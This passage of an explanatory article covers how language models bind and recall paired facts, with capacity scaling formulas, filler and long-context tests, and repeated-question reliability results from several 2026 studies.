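Size helps when the number of bindings is small and fixed. As the stories went from one object in one place to four objects in four places, accuracy fell by 18 points in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model but by only 7 points in the 13-billion-parameter one. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that swapping binding tags redirects answers more reliably in larger models.

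Some of the apparent progress, though, is in answering questions rather than in binding. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's accuracy by up to 52 points when the model had to name an object's location, but brought no gain when accuracy was measured by comparing probabilities. In the smallest model, it lowered the probability-based score from 88.5% to 78%.

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Tang and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B much more reliable than CodeLlama-13B when several operations changed the same box, but Llama 3.1 is also newer and was trained differently. Even within OLMo 2, the 32B base model did worse on the probability test than the 13B one. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect a change in its training.

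### How many pairs can a model hold?

The capacity study measures how recall declines as its lists grow. Each list assigns one of 25 tasks to each of $K$ entities. Some models get even a single pair wrong, so the study rescales accuracy $p(K)$ to make 1 the model's own score with one pair and 0 a random guess among all 25 tasks:

$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - 0.04}{p(1) - 0.04}$$

The capacity, $K_{50}$, is the load at which $r$ falls to one half. About half the answers are wrong at that load (accuracy is 50% for a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time), so $K_{50}$ is far higher than the load a model can handle safely.

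Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

A model ten times as large would therefore hold about 6.6 times as many pairs. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.73$, on logarithmic scales). The estimate is loose because the models come from only four families. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so a tenfold increase in size could multiply the number of pairs by about 5 to 18. The fit excludes a twelfth model because it was still above its halfway point at 64 pairs, the longest list in the test.

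A coarser test of 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters gives a different picture. It records the first list length in the test at which a model falls below its halfway point:

| Family | Parameters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

The largest Pythia model here has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the formula would predict about 16 times the capacity, yet the result barely changed. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the formula covers only models up to 3 billion parameters. Within that range, Pythia improved from 3 pairs to 6. Qwen2.5 improved greatly with size up to 3 billion parameters, where it reached the longest list in this test, but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse.

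The low scores overstate how well the models bind. A model that recalled the listed tasks but guessed which person each belonged to would still be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so it would reach its halfway point at about two pairs. A score of 3 therefore indicates almost no binding, and Pythia's 4 at 12 billion parameters isn't much better.

### Size or training?

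The training recipe (data, architecture and training method) may explain the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5. In the coarser test, models with recipes from before 2023 had a median of 3 pairs, and newer ones had a median of 16. But the groups overlap, since the older OPT-6.7B reached the maximum of 24 and the newer OLMoE reached only 6.

Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, the study found no detectable effect of the training recipe after controlling for size. This is weak evidence against an effect, because only three of the 11 models compared were newer. Experiments on small networks suggest that more varied training data could help, but the recipes differ in too many ways to single out one cause.

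Later training to follow instructions and match people's preferences made no measurable difference. OLMo-2-7B scored 16 pairs before this training and after each of its three stages. The test used only a few list lengths, so it could have missed a small change.

The two tests also give different results for the same model. OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 pairs in one test and 38 in the other. The GPT-2 models have a capacity of 3 pairs in one test, but in the other they did too poorly on a single pair for the study to measure their capacity. Comparisons within one test are therefore more reliable than any particular capacity figure.

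Pythia's limit doesn't seem to come from a shortage of parameters. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained only on this task, learnt to hold about 3.7 pairs, which is close to the limit for Pythia 12B. The comparison is rough because the 3.7 is based on the share of training runs that succeeded at each number of pairs. Among the successful runs, doubling the number of pairs took four to six times as many training steps.

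In some architectures, the number of parameters isn't the main limit. Linear attention drops the softmax and stores everything in one table of fixed size, like the tensor product code that Dhayalkar compares with attention. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), networks trained for recall could retrieve about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the table, so a table of 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs. Capacity depended mainly on the size of the table rather than the number of parameters. Accuracy declined smoothly as the table filled up, which is roughly what Smolensky's crosstalk would produce. A standard transformer has no such table because it keeps separate vectors for every token, so its limit is probably in how it marks pairs and looks them up.

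### What the halfway point hides

A model's capacity also depends on how much accuracy one demands. The capacity study describes each model's decline with a curve:

$$r(K) = \frac{1}{1 + (K/K_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness of the decline. Solving for the load at which the model still keeps a share $q$ of its one-pair performance gives

$$K_q = K_{50}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

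Suppose, as an invented example, that model A has a capacity of 20 pairs and a steepness of 1.8, while model B has a capacity of 40 and a steepness of 0.8. Model B looks twice as good. But if the task requires 90% of one-pair performance, A can handle

$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{1/1.8} \approx 5.9$$

pairs, and B only

$$40 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{1/0.8} \approx 2.6$$

Both values of $\beta$ lie within the range the study measured, 0.5 to 1.8. The study doesn't report such a reversal, but models with higher capacity did tend to decline more gradually (the correlation was −0.84 on logarithmic scales). The advantage of a high-capacity model may therefore be smaller for someone who needs 90% accuracy than the halfway point suggests.

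A model's measured capacity after filler text also depends on which starting score the researcher uses. Suppose a model recalls one pair 96% of the time, but only 70% of the time after 256 tokens of irrelevant text. If capacity is the number of pairs the model can hold before its accuracy falls halfway to a random guess, the threshold is 50% using the first score and 37% using the second. The model can hold more pairs before it falls to 37%, so the second score gives a higher capacity. The models kept a median of 54% of their capacity when measured from the score without filler text, and 96% when measured from the score with it.

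Both figures are correct. Filler mostly made the models worse at recalling any pair, and had little further effect on how quickly recall fell as the list grew. The score without filler is the better reference for measuring correct answers, because the other method leaves out the loss from filler.

Capacity on a clean list also does little to predict how well a model performs when filler is added. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models scored between 27% and 96%. With 256 tokens of filler, they all scored between 10% and 31%, where guessing among the eight listed tasks would give 12.5%. Scores didn't fall more slowly for the models with the highest capacities than for the rest.

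### Long texts and crowded texts

Filler text affects some newer models much less, at least when there is only one pair to remember. The 256 tokens of filler lowered Pythia-410M's score by 54 points, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's by less than 2. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) tested recall of a single statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Qwen2.5-1.5B still recalled the code at least 96% of the time.

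When Liu filled the same space with other statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of this drop comes from ambiguity in the test, not from binding failures. Liu chose the nouns at random from a list of 51, so many of the added statements gave the river a different code. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes for the river, and even a perfect reader would have had to guess which one was wanted.

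The texts with no rival code for the river are a better test of binding. On these, the study's five models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, were right 97% to 100% of the time. These were mostly the shortest texts, of 512 tokens, which have room for roughly 40 statements. That is far more than the same kind of model handles in the capacity study. The wording may explain the difference, because Liu's question repeats the statement word for word up to the code, so a model can find the matching text and copy what comes next.

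Liu also measured how much attention certain heads paid to the right statement. This predicted the models' errors far better than text length did, accounting for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, compared with 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors stayed rare until these heads gave the statement less than about 35% of their attention, then increased steeply. Liu didn't intervene on the attention, so low attention may not have caused the errors.

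Chattaraj and Raj removed the ambiguity by asking explicitly for a category's first or latest value. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, with size accounting for 49% of the variation across the 39 models. For the latest value, size accounted for only 6%, which could easily be chance. *Unable to Forget* had reported 26% for the latest value in a smaller set of models. The size of a model's context window made no difference to how well it recalled the first value.

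Reasoning models were among the best at recalling the first value. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were still right every time after 300 values per category. But o1 ranked 35th of the 39 models at recalling the latest value. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, so a model can be good at one without being bad at the other. Size helps with one question and hardly with the other, even though the lists are identical, so no single capacity can describe how well a model binds.

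### Long-context tests at the frontier

The best models of 2026 have largely mastered the simplest long-text test, which hides one fact in a long document. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) calls this test mostly solved and explains a harder one, MRCR, in which the text contains several nearly identical items and the model must return one by its place in the order, such as the third conversation on a given topic. This task resembles the lookup by order that researchers have found inside smaller models.

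OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports results for a version with eight such items:

| Length of text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 tokens–1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In the longest texts, the shortfall fell from 26 points to less than 4 in one generation of models. But even those texts contain only eight items to keep apart, while Chattaraj and Raj's hardest lists contain 13,800 pairs. They tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and there seem to be no published results on lists with that many pairs for the strongest models of late 2026.

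### Reliability

A model that answers 97% of questions about a list correctly may still be a poor choice for a task that requires the whole list. If the task depends on $m$ pairs and the model recalls each with probability $p$, the chance that it gets all of them right lies between

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - m(1-p)\} \quad\text{and}\quad p$$

If a model's accuracy is 97% on each of ten pairs, its chance of getting all ten right is between 70%, if the errors never coincide, and 97%, if they always do. If the errors are independent, the chance is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. The capacity study can't show which figure is right because it uses only one question per list.

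In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability in current models, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 groups of four. Questions in a group pose the same underlying task but differ in names, clause order or picture details. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each question in a group four times.

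The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They met the stricter standard for an average of 86% of groups, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

Errors were usually concentrated in a single question of the group. In 61% to 85% of the groups where one of the 12 best models made any error, it erred on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models did so. The models can evidently do these tasks, but some detail of the wording or picture occasionally causes an error.

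These results measure general reliability and relate only indirectly to binding. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. On groups without images, the nine best models met the strict standard 83% to 97% of the time. The category closest to binding, following objects through a series of moves, has only six groups, which is too few for a firm conclusion about any one model.

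The test also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human readers answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested them on repeated attempts or reworded versions.

### Disappearing or moving?

Binding failures may be disappearing. Models with 70 billion parameters rarely lose track of objects in short stories, and GPT-6 Astra can pick out one of eight similar items in half a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which many other strong models got wrong.

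Another reading is that, as models grow, failures only move to longer, more crowded or more oddly phrased input. In Chattaraj and Raj's lists, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to almost zero in the longest lists, and model size made little difference. Kelly and colleagues found that the best models still fail on some reworded questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different.

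The two readings are compatible, because any system with limited memory fails at some load. It matters to users whether their requests reach that load. Short lists and plainly worded facts now seem to fall below it, but this is less clear for summaries. Llama 3.3 70B still linked facts wrongly when it summarised short conversations, a difficulty that the number of pairs in a list doesn't capture. Newer models may well have improved at summaries, but the long-context scores don't show it.

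Researchers outside the companies do not know how the best closed models improved, because studying a model's internal vectors requires access to its weights. These models might have more distinct tags or more dependable lookups. They might also rely on written reasoning.

Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning can greatly improve results. GPT-6.2 Astra met the strict standard on 92% of groups when it wrote an average of 204 tokens of reasoning, but on only 74% when it wrote 14. On groups that involve arithmetic, sorting or following rules, its score fell from 98% to 57% with the shorter reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at its highest and lowest reasoning settings, though even the lowest allowed it nearly 800 tokens on average. Across the 18 models, higher settings improved results on tracking objects through a series of moves by an average of 19 points.

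OpenAI has also given Astra a way to keep notes during long programming sessions and to search text that no longer fits in its context. A model with these tools can look up a pair again, so it could make fewer binding errors even if it couldn't hold more pairs at once.
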